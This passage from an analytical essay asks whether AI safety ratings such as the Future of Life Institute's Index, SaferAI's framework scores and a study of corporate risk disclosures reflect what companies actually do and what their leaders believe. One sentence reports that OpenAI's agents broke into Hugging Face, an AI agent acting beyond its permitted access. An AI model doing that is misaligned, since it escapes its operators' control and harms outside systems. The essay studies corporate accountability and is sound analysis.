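The other companies on the Index give mixed evidence on whether leaders' statements about safety match their companies' conduct. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", and Mistral came last with a score of 0.33. Peng Zhang of the Chinese company Z.ai was the only one of the nine chief executives to sign an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, but Z.ai scored 0.88, a D-.

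Any link between leaders' statements and their companies' scores is also partly built in, because one of the 37 indicators is whether leaders talk publicly about catastrophic risks. That indicator is one of ten in one of the six areas. If the experts had given equal weight to each area and to each indicator within an area, it could have added at most 0.07 to a company's score, compared with the two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI. The experts were free to give it more weight.

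Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, but the scores can still fail to reflect a major policy change. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), gave Anthropic 2.67 in December. Over the next seven months, Amodei's warnings became sharper and Anthropic removed its promise to pause, the largest change to its safety policy since 2023, yet its score fell by only 0.01. The panel had gained a member, so the two editions aren't perfectly comparable. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The experts liked the new policy's detail and its provisions for outside review, though one complained that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

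### What companies admit in their own documents

A chief executive's warnings may not appear in anything the company publishes. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 documents, made up of annual reports and other material on AI, from the world's 100 most valuable listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. It recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged.

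In one study, 32% of the largest 100 companies acknowledged none of the AI risks examined, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. Thirteen of the top 100 develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of those acknowledged that AI might discriminate against people, but only two mentioned misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values.

None of the 100 companies, which include Google's parent, Alphabet, acknowledged that competition could lead developers to release unsafe AI. Investors who read only Alphabet's documents would apparently not learn of this danger, which Hassabis discussed with his biographer.

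Saeri and colleagues left out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was on the stock market when they chose their sample, so the study can't show whether the companies that warn most are also the most candid in writing. But it does show how unusual Anthropic's S-1 was. It is also slight evidence against the idea that fear sells AI in general, since most large companies that sell AI seem to prefer to write about duller risks. Annual reports are written for shareholders, though, and a company might still use fear to sell to its customers.

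### What the scores measure

These studies mostly measure what companies have written down. In the White House study, a company that kept a promise without publishing any proof scored the same as one that broke it. The Future of Life Institute also used news reports, tests of the companies' models and a survey, but only five of the nine companies answered the survey. The Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

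Companies sometimes earn marks for little more than a well-worded statement. SaferAI gave xAI half marks on whether its leaders set the right tone, citing a framework that said the company "seriously considers safety and security". Anthropic also got half marks, partly for the promise it dropped in February 2026. Raghunandan and Rajgopal made a similar complaint about ESG scores.

The choice of evidence can also change the ranking. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind on frameworks because its document was more explicit about how it would model threats and monitor its products. Google DeepMind scored well above Meta on the Index, which also counts research and the behaviour of the companies' models.

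The Index's grades for current harms come closest to measuring conduct, because they draw on tests of the models and on known incidents. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D- and xAI an F. The experts cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of children. The overall scores rank the companies in roughly the same order, which suggests that the Index measures more than what companies put in writing.

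A good grade can be a poor predictor of a company's conduct. OpenAI led in risk assessment, with a C+, in an edition published the same month that its agents broke into Hugging Face. The experts had noted a related weakness in its testing. By OpenAI's own account, outsiders finished testing its model only after the company had used it widely internally. Google scored 77% in the White House study, but three months after the period the study covered, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

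Better scores in future may be even weaker evidence of motive. The Future of Life Institute publishes the Index partly to pressure companies through their reputations. If that works, companies that care only about their image will improve alongside those that are worried about AI. That would be good for the public but would make the two kinds of company harder to tell apart. SaferAI also warns that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for show.

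California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so publishing one is no longer much evidence of concern about safety. But the state can also fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The threat of a fine makes a specific promise somewhat more credible than it was in 2023, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will".

Disclosure can change companies' conduct whatever their motives. When Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite.

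A high score is therefore some evidence that a company behaves carefully, but weaker evidence that its leaders are worried, because fear of lawsuits or a wish to attract researchers could produce the same behaviour. Low scores can be more revealing when the missing steps are easy and competitors have already taken them. In 2026 xAI didn't return the Index's survey, for the first time since the first edition. Answering its 35 questions would have taken little effort, and Musk can't blame a parent company, as Hassabis can, because he also runs xAI's parent, SpaceX.
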